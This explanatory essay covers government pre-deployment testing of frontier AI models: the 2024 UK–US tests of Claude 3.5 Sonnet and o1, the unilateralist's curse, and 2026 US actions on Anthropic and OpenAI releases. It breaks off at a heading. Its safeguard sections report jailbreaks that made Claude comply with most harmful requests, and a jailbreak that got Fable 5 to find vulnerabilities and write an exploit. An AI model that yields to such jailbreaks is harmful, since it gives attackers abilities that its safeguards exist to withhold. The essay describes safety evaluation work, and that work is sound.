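# Government testing of frontier AI models before release as a common input to developers' decisions

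## What is a government pre-deployment test, and why might developers share one?

A pre-deployment test evaluates an AI model's capabilities or safeguards before its public release. Developers test their own models this way. Since 2024, two government bodies, one British and one American, have also tested some of the most advanced models before release. Developers give them access under voluntary agreements and have no legal duty to do so.

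These tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Their generality makes them hard to test. The same model may write software, explain a virology paper and operate a computer, and its developer often learns what it can do only by trying it.

### What the testers look for

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, lists four things to evaluate in an AI system: abilities that would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; the strength of the system's own protections; and abilities that could lead people to lose control of it, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

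Most of this work consists of two kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests measure how well the developer's protections stop it from complying with harmful requests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes both kinds, as carried out in a joint British and American test in autumn 2024. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US standards agency, and the American testers worked within it. To measure capability, the testers asked the model questions and had another model grade most of the answers, with humans checking. They also ran it as an agent, giving it a task and software tools in a virtual environment and letting it take one step after another until it succeeded or ran out of steps. One American exercise used 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges of this general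 kind. Scientists also watched the model at work and probed it by hand. To test the safeguards, specialists wrote "jailbreaks", inputs meant to trick the model into answering malicious requests, and mostly succeeded.

The two kinds of test can interfere with each other, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen will look ignorant of it. Developers therefore often give the American testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Reducing or removing safeguards is one part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time and computing power to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a tester with a few weeks of access may not notice.

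A test result also does not settle whether a model should be released. It may show that the model solved more hacking exercises than its predecessor, but someone must still judge how likely anyone is to do damage with it and whether that likelihood is acceptable. The developer makes the release decision, which covers whether to offer the model to the public, when, and with which safeguards. Its release threshold is the level of estimated risk above which it will not release a model, or will do so only with added protections. The UK government said in 2023 that its institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Ministers also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities.

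### Who tests, and since when

The British body, UK AISI, began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The work changed less than the names. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the American body's main role stayed more or less the same after its first renaming, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

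Neither body is large compared with the companies whose models it tests. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), UK AISI's first chair recalled that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. A year later he had over 30 technical researchers. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

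Government testing as a joint project with industry began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives the full list. China had signed the summit's general declaration but was not part of this smaller group. The governments and companies agreed to work together to test the next generation of models before and after deployment, and the UK government (2023) announced that governments now had a role in making sure external tests took place.

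UK AISI was the first to begin pre-deployment testing, by February 2024. In April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access. In May, UK AISI confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment but did not name the model.

The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. The memoranda set up a framework for US AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release, so two competing developers had agreed to share unreleased models with the same testers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* added that US AISI planned to give both companies feedback on possible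 safety improvements, working closely with its British partners. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar American agreements in May 2026.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having the same testers might matter partly because of a problem that can catch even careful and well-meaning people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several actors who can each take a step that will affect everybody. Each wants to take it only if it does more good than harm, but each judges this alone and with some error. The step then happens whenever the most optimistic actor thinks it worthwhile, because the others can't prevent it by holding back. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two wild rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859 and expected little harm. Many other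 people could have done the same.

The idea is related to the winner's curse in auction theory: the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder put the value lower. Armstrong (2016) began his *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* from the winner's curse.

For the argument to go through, the actors must share a goal, so that they differ only in their estimates of whether the step serves it. Their errors must be independent of one another. One actor must be enough to bring the step about, and its value must be the same whoever takes it. Given all that, the mathematics is short. Let *V* be the true value of the step, negative if it is harmful. Each of *N* actors perceives *V* plus a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution function of that error, so that *F*(*x*) is the probability of an error no larger than *x*. An actor misjudges a harmful step when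 the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which has probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

All *N* actors hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

As long as *p* is above zero, this probability approaches 1 as *N* grows. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and a step's true value is −1. A lone actor wrongly judges the step worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, and 58% with five. This happens even if nobody is reckless or biased, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone takes the step, and the highest of five is usually too high. Adding actors tends to make the highest estimate less accurate, even though it tends to make the average more accurate.

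This result depends heavily on the actors' errors being independent. If five actors all relied on the same faulty evidence in the same way, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken act would stay at 16% however many actors there were.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed several solutions. The simplest is for the actors to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. Ideally, they would pool everything they know and act on the group's best joint estimate. For the five above, acting on the average of their estimates would cut the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues were cautious about how often this is feasible, because communication takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and the information may itself be dangerous to spread. The actors can also still disagree after they have all been thoroughly briefed.

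Another remedy requires no communication. A bidder at an auction should bid below her own estimate, because she wins mainly when she has guessed high. Similarly, an actor can estimate the value of a step on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and declined. In the paper's worked example, this means acting only when the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two actors, and 1 standard deviation with four. By this reasoning, a developer should set a stricter release threshold as more rivals reach the frontier. According to the paper, however, real people are unlikely to be able to do the calculation, and nobody has a single number for the value of releasing a model.

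In the last type of remedy, the actors keep their own beliefs but defer to a law, a majority vote, or even an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they halted research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines. In the paper's simulations, majority voting came close to the best attainable result.

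A serious objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raised themselves, is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in ages that were too deferential for other reasons. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes the historical record as a reason to reject their conclusion. The objection is stronger against deferring to others than against sharing evidence, since a dissenter who has seen the evidence remains free to act.

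### Where a government test might come in

Frontier developers fit the model only in part. Any one of them could make a dangerous ability public, however cautious its competitors were. There are also several of them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five major American laboratories with testing agreements in May 2026. But they compete and do not share a single goal, and a company that gains from a release has a reason to go ahead that better evidence about risk will not remove. They also do not face exactly the same step, because each releases its own model. The nearest equivalent is the release of any model with a certain level of capability and certain safeguards, and a finding about one company's model helps another company only as far as the two models are alike.

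Within those limits, a government is well placed to provide evidence that several developers can use. The UK government noted in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell each other, and suggested that its institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". It also said that most evaluations took place inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The result could be a common assessment, in which several developers use the same test findings, or the same set of tests, in their release decisions. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a limited example, since the institutes compared Anthropic's model with two from its rival OpenAI on the same tests.

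Still, pooling in the theory means that everyone sees the same evidence and the group then acts on one joint estimate. A voluntary government test can provide at most the shared evidence, and it doesn't always do that. The institutes shared their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic before the 22 October 2024 release, and published a summary four weeks after it. Each developer then combines the government's findings with its own private evidence and applies its own release threshold. Can a government test have the same effect as pooled information when each developer still decides for itself?

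## What did the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 measure and find?

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published technical reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports include the tasks, scores and error estimates, so readers can check how much a developer about to release a model, and its rivals, could each have learned from a government test.

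### How the institutes ran the tests

The two institutes had already cooperated more loosely. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that UK AISI tested the original version of the model before release and passed the results to US AISI. Both institutes tested the upgraded version themselves, during what they called a limited period of access.

In their report on that test, US AISI and UK AISI described four steps. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that had held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments to fix the problems they found. Next, they ran the full set of tests. Finally, they reviewed and wrote up the results, correcting a few more bugs on the way. With o1, the full run still had faults, so staff returned to the practice tasks, made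 more repairs and ran everything again. Without this work, a low score might only mean that the model had trouble with the testers' software.

In the agent tests, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the output to the next prompt. The tools included a command line, Python and, for hacking tasks, a program for taking apart compiled software. The American hacking tests allowed 100 messages per attempt.

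The testers' main score for the hacking tasks was Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts, because an attacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. They also gave the same tasks to models that were already publicly available, including the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model can do no more than a model the public has had for months, releasing it probably adds little danger of the kind tested.

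"Joint" slightly overstates how closely the tests were combined. The US and UK institutes each ran their own tests, and worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. NIST called the tests "separate but complementary", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described them as "parallel". The two sets of results are more independent in their tasks than in their methods, because the institutes' agents followed the same basic loop with much the same tools, and the US institute borrowed attack prompts from the UK institute to test Claude's safeguards.

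OpenAI, like Anthropic, received the initial findings before its model came out. The findings became public 13 days after o1's release on 5 December 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentioned the joint test without giving its results, and OpenAI wrote that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report". A rival developer that relied on published material would therefore have learned the findings only after the release.

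### Biology

Only the American biology results are public. UK AISI withheld its findings on both models.

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Its creators had tested PhD-level experts on the questions, which gave the testers a human score for comparison. US AISI used 1,166 of the 1,967 questions, drawn from five of the eight categories: 600 on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on molecular cloning (copying and recombining pieces of DNA), 108 on laboratory protocols, 181 on figures from research papers, and 244 on tables from such papers. It chose practical questions over textbook ones because models already answered textbook questions about as well as experts did, so a slightly higher score would have meant little.

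Claude did about as well as the experts on tables and clearly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. It did slightly better than the experts on sequences, but only when it could use Python and some standard biology software. The experts also had tools for those questions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported a similar pattern for o1. It matched the experts on tables and fell short in the other four categories, though it came close on sequences when it had tools. It reached the expert level on cloning when the testers ran each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer.

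For the o1 test, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Most models then did worse, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had overstated their ability. The new format could also understate it. For example, the marking scheme counted 380 as wrong when the answer key had 379.

A developer could learn from these results that its model was about as good as its competitors' at questions about laboratory work, but not whether the model would help someone make a weapon. US AISI noted in the Claude report that it had tested practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. A month later, it was still uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, and it suggested studies in which people carry out laboratory tasks with a model's help.

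### Hacking and programming

To test hacking ability, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from four professional-level competitions. In these challenges, the player finds a hidden string of characters by breaking into a deliberately flawed system or cracking a code. The time the first team took to solve each challenge in competition, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours, provided a rough human baseline. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes.

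UK AISI used 47 other tasks of the same general kind. It took 15 from a public competition and had experts write the other 32 privately, which made it less likely that the answers had appeared in a model's training data. Reviewers then rated how skilled a person would have to be to solve each task. The "technical non-expert" level meant someone like a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security. A "cybersecurity apprentice" had one to three years of professional experience. Above these were the practitioner and expert levels, for which UK AISI had only a few tasks, and two nation-state levels, for which it had none. The human standard here was the reviewers' judgement, since UK AISI did not have people at each level attempt the tasks.

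The two institutes divided the tests of software and AI development in a similar way. US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public collection in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% usually meant equalling the best human entry. UK AISI used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. It adapted just over half of the families from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR and UK AISI estimated that the tasks would take a human expert from a few minutes to many hours.

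The table compares each new model's score with that of the best comparison model in the same round of tests. Where the institutes published two figures for one result, the table shows both.

| Test and tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert, Pass@10 (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
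| Hacking, apprentice, Pass@10 (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average score (US) | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears slightly better than its competitors on most measures, but few of the differences are meaningful. Its lead on MLAgentBench was not statistically significant, and on Cybench it was one task behind.

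The institutes tested the upgraded Claude again in the second round as a comparison for o1, which gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. In a month, its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35% and its apprentice-level score from 36% to 46%, while its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49%. The rules had changed slightly between rounds; for example, the limit on an MLAgentBench attempt rose from 60 messages to 100. Still, if one model's score can move by eight or ten points between rounds, a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

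UK AISI also tested what Claude could do with a person's help, which is closer to how a criminal might use it. When the model failed a task, a tester gave it hints or corrected its approach and noted how much help it needed. On one hard task, Claude found two of the three weaknesses in the target but could not complete the core of the attack, even with extra hints. On an apprentice-level task, it failed even after the tester had supplied the right strategy and part of the code. The evidence is close to anecdotal because there were so few tasks, but it suggests that Claude didn't fail just because it was missing one clue.

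### Two pictures of o1

The o1 hacking results are the most instructive, because the two teams tested the same model and seem at first to disagree. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of their tasks, against 35% for the best comparison models. o1 solved every challenge that any of those models had solved, plus three more. The British team found that o1 solved 79% of tasks at the non-expert level, against 90% for the upgraded Claude. At the apprentice level, o1 either matched Claude or did worse.

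That last result is unclear because the institutes published two versions of it. The overview of the hacking tests in their technical report gives both o1 and Claude 46%. The detailed results later in the report give o1 36%, as does the online summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. There were 13 apprentice-level tasks, and solving six of them gives 46%, but no whole number of solved tasks gives 36%. o1 also scored 36% on the subset of apprentice-level tasks about discovering vulnerabilities. The lower figure may therefore be a mistake, but the published material doesn't establish which is correct.

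The ten-point gap in the American results makes it plausible, but does not prove, that o1 was better than the best comparison models. The institutes gave each score a standard error, which estimates how far it might have moved with a different sample of tasks. This was 8.0 points for o1 and 7.6 for the best comparison models, so the ranges around the two scores overlap. However, every model attempted the same 40 tasks, so their results can also be compared task by task. o1 solved 18 tasks, including all 14 that each of the best comparison models solved. o1 therefore solved four tasks that each of them failed. If two equally good models differed on four tasks, the same model would solve all four about one time in eight.

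The three challenges that only o1 solved were all cryptography puzzles. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three, and the last in only one. Its consistent success on the first looks like a real new ability, but it could easily have failed the last, which would have lowered its score to 42.5%.

The British figures are even less precise at the apprentice level, which had only 13 tasks, each worth almost eight points. By the institutes' formula, a score of 46% on those tasks has a standard error of about 14 points. If the non-expert level had 29 tasks, as in the Claude test, the gap between 79% and 90% is three tasks. UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best comparison models at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and on non-expert tasks involving networks and operating systems.

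The choice of tasks may explain much of the rest. Cryptography made up 15 of Cybench's 40 challenges. UK AISI classed its tasks by what an attacker needs to do, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it or working through a network, and had no separate category for cryptography. A model that improved mainly at cryptography would gain a lot on the American test and perhaps very little on the British one.

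So the two results are compatible, and they support the institutes' published conclusion that o1 was largely on a par with models already available, except that it could solve some additional cryptography challenges. They do not show whether o1 or Claude was better at hacking overall. A developer might have thought o1 was a clear step forward if it had seen only the American score, or a small step back if it had seen only the British scores.

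### Claude's safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only for Claude. The o1 that they received did not yet have all the protections planned for the public version.

Both teams gave Claude malicious requests, using jailbreaks mostly taken or adapted from public sources. US AISI used HarmBench, a public collection of such requests. UK AISI used part of HarmBench, along with a set of harmful tasks for agents and a private set of requests about criminal activity that it developed in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

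Without a jailbreak, Claude gave unhelpful answers to 98% of the American team's requests. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of its answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. UK AISI tried an attack built for the previous version of Claude, without adjusting it for the new one. The new version complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests at the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. The previous version had complied with almost 99% at the first attempt, so the new one resisted this attack a little better, but another attack worked better on the new version than on the old. The team concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and that other developers' public systems had shown the same weakness.

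A jailbroken model might comply with every request but answer badly. UK AISI checked for this by applying its attack to harmless, graduate-level science questions, and Claude's accuracy barely changed, from 60.6% to 60.1%. US AISI had a language model grade how helpful the answers were. The grader was an unreleased version of Claude that would not refuse to read harmful text. On a sample of 50 answers, it gave the same score as the American staff 32 times and differed by more than one point only three times. That seems accurate enough to show that the jailbreaks worked, but not to make fine comparisons between them.

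These were the best-supported findings in either report, with effects far larger than the margins of error. They covered only the model's built-in refusals. Because developers have other ways to prevent misuse, the institutes declined to draw a conclusion about Claude's overall risk from these findings.

### What the institutes would not claim

Most of the limits the institutes described would make a model look weaker than it was. The o1 they tested was an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions. These problems may have lowered o1's scores. On a set of British tasks in which some tools were deliberately faulty, it succeeded in 24% of attempts,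 while its predecessor, o1-preview, succeeded in 73%.

The institutes also had limited time, and they expected users to discover techniques that they had not found. They spent much less on running the models than a person would have cost for the same tasks, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more out of a model. In the hacking tests, UK AISI tried only one agent design and said that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Other tests can also fail to draw out a model's full abilities, a problem known as under-elicitation. The results could also have overstated the models' abilities, since many of the tasks were public and a model might have trained on the answers. UK AISI found that Claude did slightly worse on private hacking tasks than on public ones, but it had too few tasks to tell whether such training was the reason.

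The test results are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. OpenAI's o1 had failed every attack-planning and execution task at apprentice level or above, but in 2026 UK AISI reported that the company's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

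Both reports open with the same disclaimer, that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes measured a few abilities at one moment and did not gather the other information needed to judge the size and likelihood of a risk. They named no score at which a developer should hold a model back. Anthropic applied its own standard and judged from its own analysis that the upgraded Claude did not need "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter level of protection under the company's safety policy.

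## Who decides on release after a government test?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves to release Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and neither institute could have stopped them. In June 2026 the US government used formal authority, a legal order backed by penalties, to make Anthropic restrict two models it had already released. That month it also used informal pressure, a request with no published legal order behind it, to persuade OpenAI to hold back a model it was about to launch. Where neither applies, the developer decides whether to release a model and how much weight to give a government finding.

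### What the agreements require

The American agreements give the government access to models but no say over their release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements, and on 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with reduced safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Nothing NIST has announced requires a developer to wait for the results, act on them, or explain why it did not do so.

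The companies had reasons to sign anyway. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing sources at leading AI companies, reported that the developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", which were hypothetical at the time.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former "AI czar", and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

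The final text is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its third section, on releasing frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things. They had to consult NIST, where the American testers work, but only as one of several bodies.

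The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark for how good a model is at hacking and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, designates a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so several companies could in principle see the same classified findings, but none has a right to see them.

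They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating company can ask whether a model it is working on meets the designation. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Accounts differ on when the 30 days end. The order puts the government's access before the developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The law firm Cooley read it the same way in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Mitchell described a review before release, and Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* described up to a month of vetting before public release. The Congressional Research Service used the order's narrower wording in one passage and referred to public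 release in another.

If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's 30 days could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, and it doesn't cover a developer that releases a model to the public without giving it to partners first. Thirty days is a maximum, so a participating company could offer less.

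Under its final clause, the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so it does not guarantee that the government will never block a release. Section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

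The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It was still unpublished in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, so its terms are known only from people who attended briefings.

Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out a 30-day review, during which companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it.

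Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. That would avoid the problem the institutes had with o1, when they tested an early version that had trouble using its tools, but it would also leave the developer less time to fix whatever the testers found. These accounts describe no power for reviewers to refuse a release.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

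Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic used its own discretion in releasing Fable 5 after government testing. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break the safeguards, without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities.

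Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

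The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic therefore considered the jailbreak minor. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check, and the government's letter contained no technical argument against it.

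Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards in place before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the reason for keeping Fable 5 offline did not come from the government's own testers. One company's report affected the model's availability more than all the testing before launch.

The legal basis for the letter was weak in places. The law firm Mayer Brown examined it in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities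 gave that concern a factual basis.

However, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet without receiving its code was not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it. Lutnick had also turned a rule about particular countries into a requirement covering all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

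Commerce withdrew the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted them on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but his letter left those on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often.

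The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, provide computing power for government research, and notify officials when it found serious jailbreaks, but it did not promise to wait for the government's approval.

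This is the clearest case of formal authority. The government stopped general access to a frontier model within hours, and Anthropic complied although it disagreed. Its compliance did not settle whether a court would have upheld the order.

A government veto can also weaken the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of five actors, at least one took the harmful step 58% of the time. Suppose the five are developers and the government must also agree. If the government has the same 16% chance of a mistake, and its mistakes are independent of theirs, the harmful step happens only about 9% of the time (0.58 × 0.16). But the government would also wrongly block 16% of steps that were as beneficial as the first was harmful. The veto protects less if officials rely on the developers' evidence, because both will then tend to make the same mistakes. And in June the veto came three days after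 the release, too late to prevent any harm the model might have caused in that time.

### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to offer it first to a small group of government-approved partners, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source also said that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

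On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements, along with an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

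The government changed the timing and audience of an OpenAI model release, apparently without using any legal power. The evidence of informal pressure is good because OpenAI itself reported the change and said it would have preferred otherwise.

OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation critical of the administration, was certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. The source also said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted adequate safeguards. OpenAI may have begun cooperating for its own reasons and later found it harder to refuse.

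### Who chooses the early users

The government may also influence releases by deciding who gets a model first. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was taking over decisions on which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had chosen these organisations themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. The reported change involved Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

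Other outlets repeated the story with varying confidence. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* stated that partner lists now required government approval. Quartz (2026) wrote only that the administration was "moving to" take control. In Greece, Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* said this might follow if the government applied the new mechanism.

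A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves AI releases and said that participation in its tests is voluntary. The official added that companies remain responsible for the timing and scope of their releases, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*.

That statement fits the text of the June order, under which developers may choose partners in collaboration with the government, but it doesn't fit the events of June very well. From 26 to 30 June, Lutnick's exemption determined which partners could have Mythos 5 without a licence, so the government had formal authority over that partner list. By contrast, OpenAI said only that it had shared its list of participants with the government. For the period after the export controls ended, the evidence for a general approval requirement comes from unnamed sources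 and a disputed report. It supports the claim that the government influences partner lists, but does not establish that companies need permission.

### What the critics object to

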